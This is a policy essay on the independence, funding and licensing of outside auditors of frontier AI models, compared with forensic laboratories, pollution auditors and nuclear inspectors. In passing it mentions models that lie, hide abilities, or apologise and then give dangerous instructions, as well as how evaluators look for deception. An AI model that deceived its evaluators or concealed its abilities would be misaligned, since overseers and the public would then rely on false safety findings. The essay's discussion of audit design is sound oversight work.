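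The best detectors are now far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on 1,992 human passages and AI-written counterparts. The best, Pangram, almost never flagged human writing or missed AI text, and it was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much more AI text. The open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of the human writing. These results cover the AI models and kinds of text tested, and newer models may write differently.

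Even a good AI detector wrongly flags many honest students if it checks enough essays. When Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, it said it had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before. If students had written all of those papers without AI, a false positive rate of 1%, the maximum Turnitin claimed, would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

Hospitals had a similar experience with a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic, a maker of medical records software, had sold it to hundreds of hospitals by the time Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. Epic objected that the Michigan hospital had not tuned the program to its own patients, but buyers could not easily have known how much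 that mattered.

Vendors can correct an AI product quickly, but a better version released later does not clear the record of a student who was accused in 2023 using that year's version.

### Recalling a mistaken audit

Likewise, if an auditor discovers that its method was wrong, correcting the method helps future clients, but people may still be relying on the old reports. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard used to accredit laboratories, already requires a laboratory in this position to notify customers and recall its work where necessary. American financial auditors must also act if they learn of facts that would have changed their report. If the client refuses to tell the people relying on the report, the auditor must tell regulators and anyone it knows is relying on it.

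An AI auditor's recall might work like this. Suppose an audit firm finds that, for eight months, its scoring program has counted any answer beginning with an apology as a refusal, even though some models apologised and then gave the dangerous instructions. The firm lists every audit that used this version of the program, corrects the error and rescores the saved answers. It finds that three of its 12 reports reached the wrong conclusion, seven were right, and two cannot be checked because the developers did not let the firm keep transcripts. It should withdraw the three wrong reports and tell readers of the two it cannot check that those reports' conclusions are now unsupported.

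All of this depends on someone having kept the answers, the scoring program and the exact model version. California's ten-year retention rule should help. The Illinois law lets developers forbid auditors to take copies, which makes retention less likely, so developers there should at least have to preserve the material themselves.

Finding the people who relied on a report is harder. Beaman's commission had no central list of the people Motherisk had tested, and many of the addresses it had were out of date. An auditor knows its client, but probably not the insurer, hospital or city government that read the published summary. A public register could give every report a number and a current status, and anyone who relied on a report could sign up for notices about it.

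The notices also have to reach the right people in time. In 2005 the FBI sent letters about bullet lead to about 300 laboratories and agencies and asked them to forward the letters to prosecutors. Two years later, as FBI (2007) acknowledges, reporters from *The Washington Post* and CBS News showed that the message had been unclear and often had not reached the people who needed it. The bureau sent a second round of letters and promised to contact prosecutors individually about questionable testimony. In Canada, Ontario told agencies in April 2015 to stop relying on Motherisk's tests, but Nova Scotia did not do so until a year later.

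Delay can make a recall useless. In 1997 the Justice Department's inspector general published a critical report on the FBI laboratory. Four days later, Texas executed Benjamin Boyle, whose case no one had yet identified as affected. An independent scientist later found the laboratory's analysis in his case unsupportable. AI audits will rarely have such high stakes for a single identifiable person, but a dangerous model could stay in use while the auditor and developer argue about the wording of a notice.

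Audit contracts should therefore specify who must give notice of a past mistake, how quickly, and whether the auditor may go to regulators and the public without the developer's consent. They would also have to provide funding to search for such mistakes. Otherwise, an auditor that suspects one would have to spend its own money to prove itself wrong, which would also embarrass its client.

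## Who pays the auditor, and how independence is lost

An auditor that withdraws a mistaken report usually embarrasses the client that will decide whether to hire it again. This threatens the auditor's independence, but payment is only one source of pressure. An overseer is captured when its judgement becomes biased towards the interests of those it oversees, those who pay it or its own profession. This can happen to experts who sincerely believe they are being fair.

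### Three kinds of capture in one laboratory

North Carolina's state crime laboratory has faced pressure from its funding, its employer and its own profession. Under state law, courts charge convicted defendants, but not acquitted ones, $600 to support the laboratory if it worked on their case. In *The Criminal Justice System Creates Incentives for False Convictions* (2013), Roger Koppl and Meghan Sacks criticised this and similar fees in other states. The fees give a laboratory's managers a reason to prefer convictions, although no analyst collects the money personally and nobody seems to have measured whether the fees change results.

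The laboratory also belonged to the State Bureau of Investigation, a police agency, so its analysts shared an employer with detectives. In 1993 a jury convicted Greg Taylor of murder after hearing that a stain on his vehicle had given chemical indications of blood. The analyst had also run a more specific test, which did not confirm blood, but left that result out of the report. Taylor spent almost 17 years in prison. After his release in 2010, two former FBI officials reviewed the laboratory's files and found 230 cases from 1987 to 2003 in which reports omitted or misdescribed such results.

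The practice continued through years of accreditation. American crime laboratory directors had founded the accreditor, and its inspectors mostly worked for other crime laboratories. The inspectors gained nothing from a conviction in North Carolina, but they may have seen nothing odd in a report written to suit the police. When members of a profession write their own standards and inspect each other, they can easily mistake a shared bad habit for normal practice.

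Each pressure needs its own remedy. Abolishing the fee would not have distanced the analysts from the detectives, and separating the laboratory from the police would not have changed what other laboratories considered normal.

### Experts who thought one side had hired them

Real trials cannot show whether payment sways experts, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. Daniel Murrie and colleagues avoided this problem in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by assigning experts to a side at random. They trained forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to use two common tools for judging how dangerous an offender is, then paid 108 of them to score the same case files. Each expert met briefly with a lawyer who claimed to work for either the prosecution or the defence.

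One of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist, requires experts to judge traits such as lack of remorse. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores on it than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap on any file was about 0.85 of a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score that offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The gap was smaller on the other tool, which relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and past convictions.

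The averages do not show that every expert favored the side that hired them. Experts in real cases also expect cross-examination, which might restrain them, but they may have worked with the same lawyers for years, which could increase their bias. The experts in the study had only a short meeting. The difference between the two tools matters for AI auditing because an auditor who rates a developer's safety culture as "adequate" has much more room for bias than one who counts how many of 600 dangerous requests got through.

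### Information that examiners do not need

Employers and colleagues can influence an expert without offering money, just by talking about the case. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Itiel Dror, with David Charlton and Ailsa Péron, gave five fingerprint examiners each a pair of prints that they had themselves declared a match about five years earlier. The researchers told them that the pair came from a well-known case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Only one examiner still called the prints a match. Three said they did not match, and one could not decide.

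Five people is a small sample, and a famous error is an unusually strong hint. Dror and Charlton then ran a subtler test, in which six examiners re-examined 48 pairs of prints from their old cases. Half the pairs came with a hint, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed four of the 24 decisions that came with a hint and two of the 24 that did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Becky Hall and Emma Player (2008) gave 70 examiners the same print with a story about either a forgery or a murder, and found that the story had no effect on their conclusions. The murder story was more upsetting, but neither story suggested what the examiners should conclude.

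DNA mixtures leave more room for interpretation. In 2011 Dror and Greg Hampikian studied a mixture from a rape case in Georgia. The original analysts knew that another defendant had implicated the suspect, and had concluded that he could be a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the data to 17 analysts at another laboratory without that background. One agreed with the original conclusion, four found the data inconclusive and 12 excluded the suspect. The laboratories may have followed different rules, so the background may not explain all of the disagreement.

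The evidence suggests that irrelevant information matters most when it points to an answer and the data are ambiguous. Forensic laboratories can have a case manager pass analysts only the information they need, as Houston does. AI evaluators could do something similar. Someone who reads transcripts for signs of deception does not need to know which ones come from the model the company is about to launch. The evaluator could also record a judgement before hearing the developer's explanation. These precautions take extra time and would not suit every task. An evaluator investigating an incident, for example, needs to know what happened.

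### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that required many of its factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year trial of a different system.

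Working with the state's pollution regulator, the economists randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in one group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other group, the economists assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the economists also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

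Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, when 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because their operators expected the regulator to see the true figures.

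Some audit firms worked in both groups of the trial at the same time, and these firms reported more honestly under the new system. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore cannot explain the result.

The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements all began together. Only the accuracy bonus came later, so comparing the two years gives a rough idea of its effect, though other things may also have changed.

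Only some of these parts would work as separate policies. A regulator could order repeat measurements while companies still chose their auditors, and this would probably help if inaccurate auditors lost their licences. Paying auditors from a central pool would achieve little if companies still chose them, because lenient auditors would still get the work. If a regulator assigned the auditors but left the companies to pay them, a company could delay the fee or argue it down.

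Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015. AI regulators would find this harder to do, because it requires a pool of competent auditors and few people can yet audit a frontier model. There are also only a handful of developers, so an assigned auditor will often deal with the same company again and may hope to work there one day. Having a second team repeat the audit is more promising, because it can test an exact copy of the model. But the two teams might disagree about what their results mean, and they couldn't settle it as the engineers in Gujarat could, by measuring the same chimney.

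### How Anthropic chose its evaluators

Frontier developers are in much the same position as Gujarat's factories were before the trial. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluations typically happen when a developer invites or pays an evaluator, and the developer controls the terms. They compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency could go to another.

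In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, as reported in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). These "embedded" evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first.

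Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

Accenture already had a large stake in Anthropic's success. The previous December, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture also sells its clients services built on Claude, so a damning report could cost it more than the evaluation contract.

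As Stanciuc notes, Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government funds, but said that neither exists yet. This is a fair reason for paying an evaluator directly, but not for choosing one with such close commercial ties. Anthropic's case for Accenture is that the firm knows how businesses use AI. That knowledge is useful, but a company could get it from an adviser without calling the adviser independent.

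Anthropic has since added evaluators with fewer commercial ties. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit. It listed independence as a requirement, which rules out holding equity in the company being evaluated. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to models and computing credits.

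Free access can create dependence too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects. It found that no project was more than partly independent if its researchers designed the tests but did not control the computing, funding and model access behind them. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to repeat the tests and keep them going. But the practical worry is reasonable, because evaluators who need access to future models may soften their criticism of current ones without being asked.

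### The dispute over publication

Outsiders gain little from an evaluator's access if the developer controls what the evaluator can publish. Anthropic's Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in private talks both companies had sought significant control over publication. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, who said the companies feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals.

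This fear is reasonable, since a person with an employee's access could learn how a company trains its models. But another person told Reuters that trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, an evaluator might trace a model's habit of lying to a particular training technique. That technique may be commercially valuable, but it is also the best evidence that the next model will lie. If the evaluator left it out of the report, readers would learn only that the model had lied.

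One proposed safeguard would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make evaluators more dependent on a single developer. A second proposal would have employees watch the evaluators work, which might discourage staff from speaking frankly.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. This commitment is firmer than September's general promises, but the first serious disagreement over a redaction will be a better test. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier cautionary case, in which the hiring-software company HireVue hired consultants to audit its product and controlled how their work became public.

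### Shared staff, funders and outlook

Even if auditors took no money from developers, some ties would remain. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, charities and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations that evaluate AI. The head of one member, Guidelight, had previously been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and had worked for a charity linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's followers and donors consider advanced AI a grave danger, and some of those donors have also invested in AI companies.

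Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities that funded the companies' inspectors. He judges whether a conflict matters by METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. His map of connections shows that outsiders have grounds for doubt, but it does not show that any evaluator changed a finding.

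Adan and colleagues consider a grant to leave control with the evaluator, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. Bak-Coleman argues that passing money through a charity does not remove the donors' influence. Both can be right, since a three-year grant protects an evaluator from losing funding over this year's report, but the evaluator may still worry about whether the grant will be renewed.

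The direction of any bias is also uncertain. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe might want alarming findings, while a developer would usually want reassuring ones. An evaluator with ties to both could be too lenient about a company's conduct and still exaggerate the dangers of its technology.

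Kalkar and colleagues worry more about what evaluators overlook. Evaluators often belong to the same social and professional circles as developers' staff and share their ideas about which risks matter. As a result, evaluators may study catastrophes closely and neglect ordinary harms, such as unfair treatment of job applicants. This is capture by a profession, as with the North Carolina inspectors, and changing who pays would not fix it. Hiring people from other fields would help more, even if they needed time to learn the technology.

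The developers may also try to write the standards themselves. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating a standards body for their industry. Developers know more than anyone about how their systems work, so a body without them might write impractical rules. But if they controlled it, auditors would be checking them against standards they had chosen.

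### What evaluators miss from outside

Cutting all ties with developers would make evaluators more independent but often less useful. Someone who only queries a finished product cannot see which tests the company ran and did not report, whether managers overruled the safety team, or what a more dangerous internal model can do. Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, question employees directly and find what the company has overlooked. The AI Evaluator Forum, which is more critical of the companies, asks for the same depth of access.

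Auditors sometimes criticize companies that cooperate with them. Anthropic shared unpublished material with METR for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR replied publicly, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic later gave METR more access, so it evidently did not punish the criticism. But this is only one case, and METR was disputing an argument rather than telling the company to withdraw a product.

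Outsiders working without permission have sometimes studied questions that official testers neglected. Raji and colleagues credit an independent study, Gender Shades, with prompting NIST to measure how face-recognition errors differed between demographic groups, which its regular tests had failed to do for years. Embedded evaluators should therefore add to this kind of research, not replace it.

Access also has to lead to findings that others can check. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests that giving evaluators access proves little by itself. A useful report would describe what the evaluators asked for, what they received, what they tested and what they could not establish.

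### Disclosure, bans and cooling-off periods

Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy, involving little beyond paperwork and some loss of privacy. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. This prevents hidden conflicts and lets readers discount a report, but it can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins and earned more when the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave even higher figures than those who did not, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. The experiment was a game with small stakes, but it suggests that disclosure should accompany stricter rules rather than replace them.

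Barring auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit would stop them from going easy on a client to protect a larger consulting contract, or from reviewing controls they helped design. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling their clients many kinds of consulting. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar ban for organisations that verify AI systems.

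The ban would prevent many large firms with the staff to do audits from doing them, at least for developers that are also their clients or partners. It could also keep a developer from getting the best-informed advice on fixing a fault. An auditor could still explain what was wrong and what evidence would show that the developer had fixed it, without charging to design the repair.

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A developer's former employee could not immediately audit its work, and an auditor could not immediately join a company they had just audited. The second rule matters because the hope of a well-paid job at the developer can influence an auditor who receives nothing from it now.

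Making auditors wait before they join an AI developer would seriously strain a field with so few experts. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that leading developers release a model about every two months, so someone who waited a year could miss six releases. Some researchers would refuse to become auditors if doing so closed off the best-paid jobs. A narrower rule could apply only to people who influenced an audit's conclusion, and make them wait only before joining the company they audited.

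### The AI Evaluator Forum's terms

Standard terms protect evaluators who would otherwise have to negotiate alone. The forum's standard, AEF-1, covers what an evaluator needs for a particular assessment, which Adan and colleagues summarise as sufficient access to the model, enough computing power and time, and freedom to decide the scope, methods and presentation of results. Evaluators must recuse themselves if they or their immediate family own shares in the developer.

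In September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, added that developers may not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant business with it, or tie its pay to its findings. The Illinois audit law also bars pay that depends on findings, but its ban on financial interests may not cover every ordinary commercial relationship. Accenture's arrangement, announced the day the letter appeared, seems to fail the forum's condition on other business.

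The letter also demands access equal to that of senior employees doing comparable work, direct contact with the company's board, and protection from retaliation. Developers could remove sensitive material from a report only for a limited time and for certain reasons, such as protecting "critical interests in intellectual property". Companies and evaluators already disagree about intellectual property, so the terms would be stronger if they named someone independent to settle such disputes.

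If every good evaluator insisted on these terms, a developer could not find a good one that would accept less. But the terms are voluntary, so a developer can still hire someone outside the forum, and an evaluator that insists on them may get no access at all. The forum also lets a profession write its own standards. This is less worrying when the rules restrain the evaluators' clients than when they define good evaluation, because evaluators have an interest in setting a standard they already meet.

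### Pooled funds and assigned auditors

A pooled fund would come closest to Gujarat's reform. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. Evaluators would submit plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that met the technical and security requirements. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block.

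Several existing arrangements, most of which Kalkar and colleagues describe, separate payment from control to different degrees.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | The developer | The developer | The reviewer wants to keep the client |
| British reviews of financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm | Reviews happen only when the regulator requires one |
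| Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts | Meta, through a trust | The trust holds members' contracts | The trust relies on Meta for more money |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The American government and vehicle makers | Separate committees oversee and review the research | It needs continued support from both funders |
| Proposed AI fund | Developers, through compulsory fees | The fund's administrator | It needs a law and an administrator that resists pressure |

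The fund would stop developers from rewarding lenient evaluators with repeat business. It would cost money to administer. A developer would have to give strangers access to its most sensitive systems, which makes security checks essential. Developers and evaluators would also have a reason to lobby the administrator, so Kalkar and colleagues would keep both out of its governance.

They would pay evaluators for reaching agreed stages of work and ban bonuses for favourable results or for finding more failures. This removes the temptation to soften or exaggerate findings, but a careful evaluator earns no more than a careless one that follows its plan. Gujarat's auditors could earn more for accuracy because engineers repeated their measurements. An AI fund could do the same for the parts of an evaluation that a second team can reproduce, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes.

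### Public inspectors

A government could also employ the inspectors itself. The United States does this for nuclear power, in a system that resembles embedded evaluation. Resident inspectors work at the plants every day and see almost as much as employees do. Plant owners fund the Nuclear Regulatory Commission through fees, but the commission hires the inspectors, and owners can neither choose nor dismiss them. The commission also limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, because people who work together for years tend to become friends.

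Public inspection prevents a developer from choosing, paying or excluding its inspectors. It is expensive because governments would have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Moving inspectors between developers would also lose some of the knowledge they had built up. The inspectors would answer to politicians, and a government that wants its country to lead in AI, or that buys the developers' products for its army, has reasons to prefer favorable findings.

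Political pressure on auditors is already a concern in the United States. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division, and an official who briefs the White House before publishing a result may be pressed to soften it, though the request is not evidence that anyone has changed a test result. Congress could give the centre's director a fixed term and the right to publish without approval, but the centre would still depend on politicians for its budget.

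## Whether to license auditors before their methods are proven

Even a public inspector with secure funding would lack proven ways of finding a model's hidden abilities. Legislators therefore have to decide whether to require audits now or wait until the methods are proven. Illinois and California have both decided not to wait. Illinois will require audits from 2028 but won't approve the auditors. California will approve auditors, but hiring one will be voluntary.

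### Starting early or in stages

Supporters of early requirements compare them with current practice, in which developers mostly do their own testing. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026) argues that even a well-intentioned industry can't be trusted to "grade its own homework". Brundage and colleagues distrust self-testing because people who work closely together may stop voicing doubts, and because a safety team may be pressured to approve a model in time for its launch.

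Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. Nobody had to validate those tests first, because a tester who finds a real fault can demonstrate it. A result of no faults is harder to trust, since its value depends on how many faults the test would have missed.

Early requirements would also create jobs for auditors. Few people will train if nobody has to hire them. In forensic pathology, the public posts came before the certificates. But a requirement can take effect before enough people are able to meet it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that "asking the impossible" encourages auditors to cut corners. They would start with government purchasing, by having agencies require an audit of a stated depth when they buy AI for health care or defence. They do not recommend a particular mandate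 beyond that. They also want public reports, at least every quarter, on how much auditing the field can do and how well it does it. One measure would be how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

Fathom would go further and make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, leaving it voluntary for other harms to people and property. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said in a statement on the FRONTIER Act that AI moves too fast to write perfect rules, and that competing verifiers should instead answer for real-world outcomes. But competition improves accuracy only if clients want accuracy, and many factories in Gujarat evidently did not. Fathom partly concedes this by saying that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification.

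California legislators had their own reasons to act early. In the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. A California Legislature analysis of AB 1405 quotes the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan comparing AI audits with the financial audits that reduce risk in capital markets.

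Kalkar and colleagues would instead approve auditors based on what an agency can already check, and add duties as methods improve. A standards body would separate the questions auditors can answer reliably from those nobody can yet answer reliably. An organisation would have to say when no reliable method existed for answering a question. "Insufficient evidence" would be a legitimate finding, so a developer could not earn a pass by withholding information.

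This is the most honest of the proposals, but auditors lack reliable methods for the questions that worry legislators most. It also sets no deadline for validation. Courts admitted bite-mark comparisons for decades without the supporting research appearing, and provisional approval of AI auditors could become permanent in the same way. An agency could prevent this by making each approval expire after, say, two years unless the auditor submitted results on cases with known answers.

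### Public testers and unlicensed outsiders

A government could also do the most dangerous tests itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine systems for auditing high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. Public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive, the information was sensitive or a few companies dominated the market.

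All of these conditions apply to frontier AI. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors would audit governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access, under public supervision. The United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public staff for this, as they do for nuclear safety.

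Public testers could start before any licensing system exists, and they would gain experience across several developers, much as Alexander Gettler did across thousands of bodies. However, Stein and colleagues recorded who does the auditing in each industry but did not measure which arrangement works best. In aviation, public bodies take part in every stage of auditing, yet two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Updated control software had gone into service without adequate review, as Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) recount in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

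Licences could exclude people who find faults without anyone's permission. The California Assembly committee that analysed SB 813 noted that audits of AI systems have often followed journalism or public complaints. People who were not professional auditors raised the concerns in two such cases. In 2016 ProPublica reporters described racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the company's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed it.

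California's law probably would not stop a journalist from testing a public chatbot. According to CalMatters, the law will bar unregistered people from conducting covered audits starting in 2029, but questioning a public chatbot does not involve examining a company's internal controls. The greater danger is that officials and courts will get used to ignoring anyone who isn't registered.

For now, AI companies' terms of service are a bigger obstacle to outside researchers than licensing. Brundage and colleagues report that researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action if they test a model's safety. They propose legal protection for people who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. This would help outside researchers more than exempting them from a licence, which they may not need anyway.

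### Objections from the software industry

Two weeks before California's governor signed SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, urged legislators in a letter to reject it. BSA (2026) called a state scheme for designating auditors "premature" because California had not decided which uses of AI need an outside check. It also argued that official approval would lend credibility to organisations of very uneven quality.

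BSA is right that the law does not require validated methods from applicants, and customers may assume that a state-approved auditor uses methods that work.

BSA's proposed alternatives are less convincing. It wants governments to rely on international standards and impact assessments. One international committee has already published more than 20 AI standards, but following a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 would not show whether an audit method works. An impact assessment is another form of self-assessment, in which a company examines the risks of its own system.

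The alliance's members include Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products an auditor might examine, and EY, which sells audits. The members do not all agree. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both California bills.

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had earlier opposed AB 1405, arguing that the field of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". That is a reasonable objection to compulsory audits, but legislators who accepted both it and BSA's objection could not require audits until there were qualified auditors, and could not approve auditors until they had decided what to audit. Another trade group, TechNet, objected that several states were writing rules that might conflict. A federal law would address that objection better than delay in every state.

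### What research on occupational licensing finds

Economists' research on licensing in many occupations is a reason for caution. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of the 12 studies it reviewed on quality, and with higher prices in nine of the 11 it reviewed on prices.

Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing raised wages by about 15% and reduced employment in an occupation by about 29%. Customers seemed to value licensed workers more, but not enough to offset the higher prices. A similar fall in supply would be especially harmful in AI auditing, which is already short of people.

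John Barrios's *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022) concerns a profession closer to AI auditing. American states gradually raised the education required of certified public accountants to 150 credit hours, about a year more than a bachelor's degree. Fewer people entered the profession, and the rule deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. Barrios found no sign that the accountants who qualified under it were better, but he judged them mainly by their later careers and did not count errors in their audits.

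Licensing has sometimes worked. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (D. Mark Anderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated that early twentieth-century American laws requiring midwives to hold licences reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. The laws probably helped because doctors already knew how to prevent many infections, and some midwives were not using those methods.

If that is right, a licence helps most when it spreads a practice that already works. AI auditing has some of these, such as keeping complete records and calculating how many tests a claim requires. It has no working method for detecting hidden abilities, so an exam on that subject would keep people out of the profession without making those who pass much better auditors.

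There could still be a minimum. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warned that organisations selling AI audit credentials would compete by making their training cheaper and faster. They want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials. A modest minimum would exclude people whose only qualification was a paid 90-minute course, and would probably exclude few good auditors. California's register is cheaper still for applicants because it has no examination, but for the same reason customers cannot learn much from it about an auditor's competence.

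### How far the forensic comparison holds

An AI audit can go out of date in a way that a toxicologist's report on a driver's blood sample does not, because the developer can change the model the day after the audit. A thorough audit takes months, and leading developers release a model about every two months, so an auditor could sign a report on a model that customers no longer use.

Other parts of a product can change too. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents about auditing whole AI systems, meaning a model and the software, people and other systems around it. They warn that audits of the model alone miss failures that arise when these parts interact. About two thirds of the documents proposed a way of auditing such systems rather than applying an existing one. Their search ended in late 2024, so newer work may be more practical.

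Rapid change in AI systems weakens the case for certifying a product, because the certificate soon describes an outdated version, but it strengthens the case for credentialing the auditor. Customers have little time to find out whether a report was right before it goes out of date, and the auditor's general competence is one of the few things that carry over to the next version. Because new audits are constantly needed, excluding competent people also does more harm.

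One drawback of having so few clients is that an auditor may depend heavily on each of them for income. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier auditors can stay below those limits, and simple arithmetic supports their doubt. If a specialist firm audited all six companies in the White House accord and charged them equally, each would supply about 17% of its income. A firm that earned $2 million from one developer would need total revenue of more than $13 million to stay under 15%. Large consulting firms could easily reach that revenue, but many of them have other business with the developers.

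The small number of buyers for AI audits strengthens the case for public approval. A licence usually protects buyers who cannot judge quality, but a frontier developer may know that an auditor is weak and hire it for that reason. Crime laboratories also depended on one dominant customer, the police, and accreditation did not free them from police influence. But a state that expects only a handful of audits a year does not have to license a whole profession. It could approve the lead auditor and testing plan for each audit, which would be quicker and leave everyone else free to work.

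A clearer weakness in the case for credentials is that AI tests go out of date quickly. American toxicologists still validate methods against a 2019 standard, while OpenAI gave up on two coding benchmarks in 2026 alone. An exam based on the best current benchmarks could be obsolete before the first candidates received their results.

Brundage and colleagues would therefore give a standard lasting goals and let the methods change. Examiners could likewise test lasting skills, such as recognising when a sample is too small to support a claim. Changing methods are also a reason not to wait for international standards, which take many years to develop, according to the California Chamber of Commerce. A detailed standard for model tests begun today might describe tests that nobody uses by the time it is published. Standards for record-keeping and conflicts of interest would last longer.

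### Credentials when software does the auditing

Faveri and colleagues noted in 2024 that auditors had to learn how to audit AI while AI was changing how they worked. That change is now well advanced, and in the 2026 sabotage test AI auditors did about as well as people. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, so they can apply the same method to every client and repeat it as systems change. An examination that made people write prompts and score answers by hand would soon test them on work that software does.

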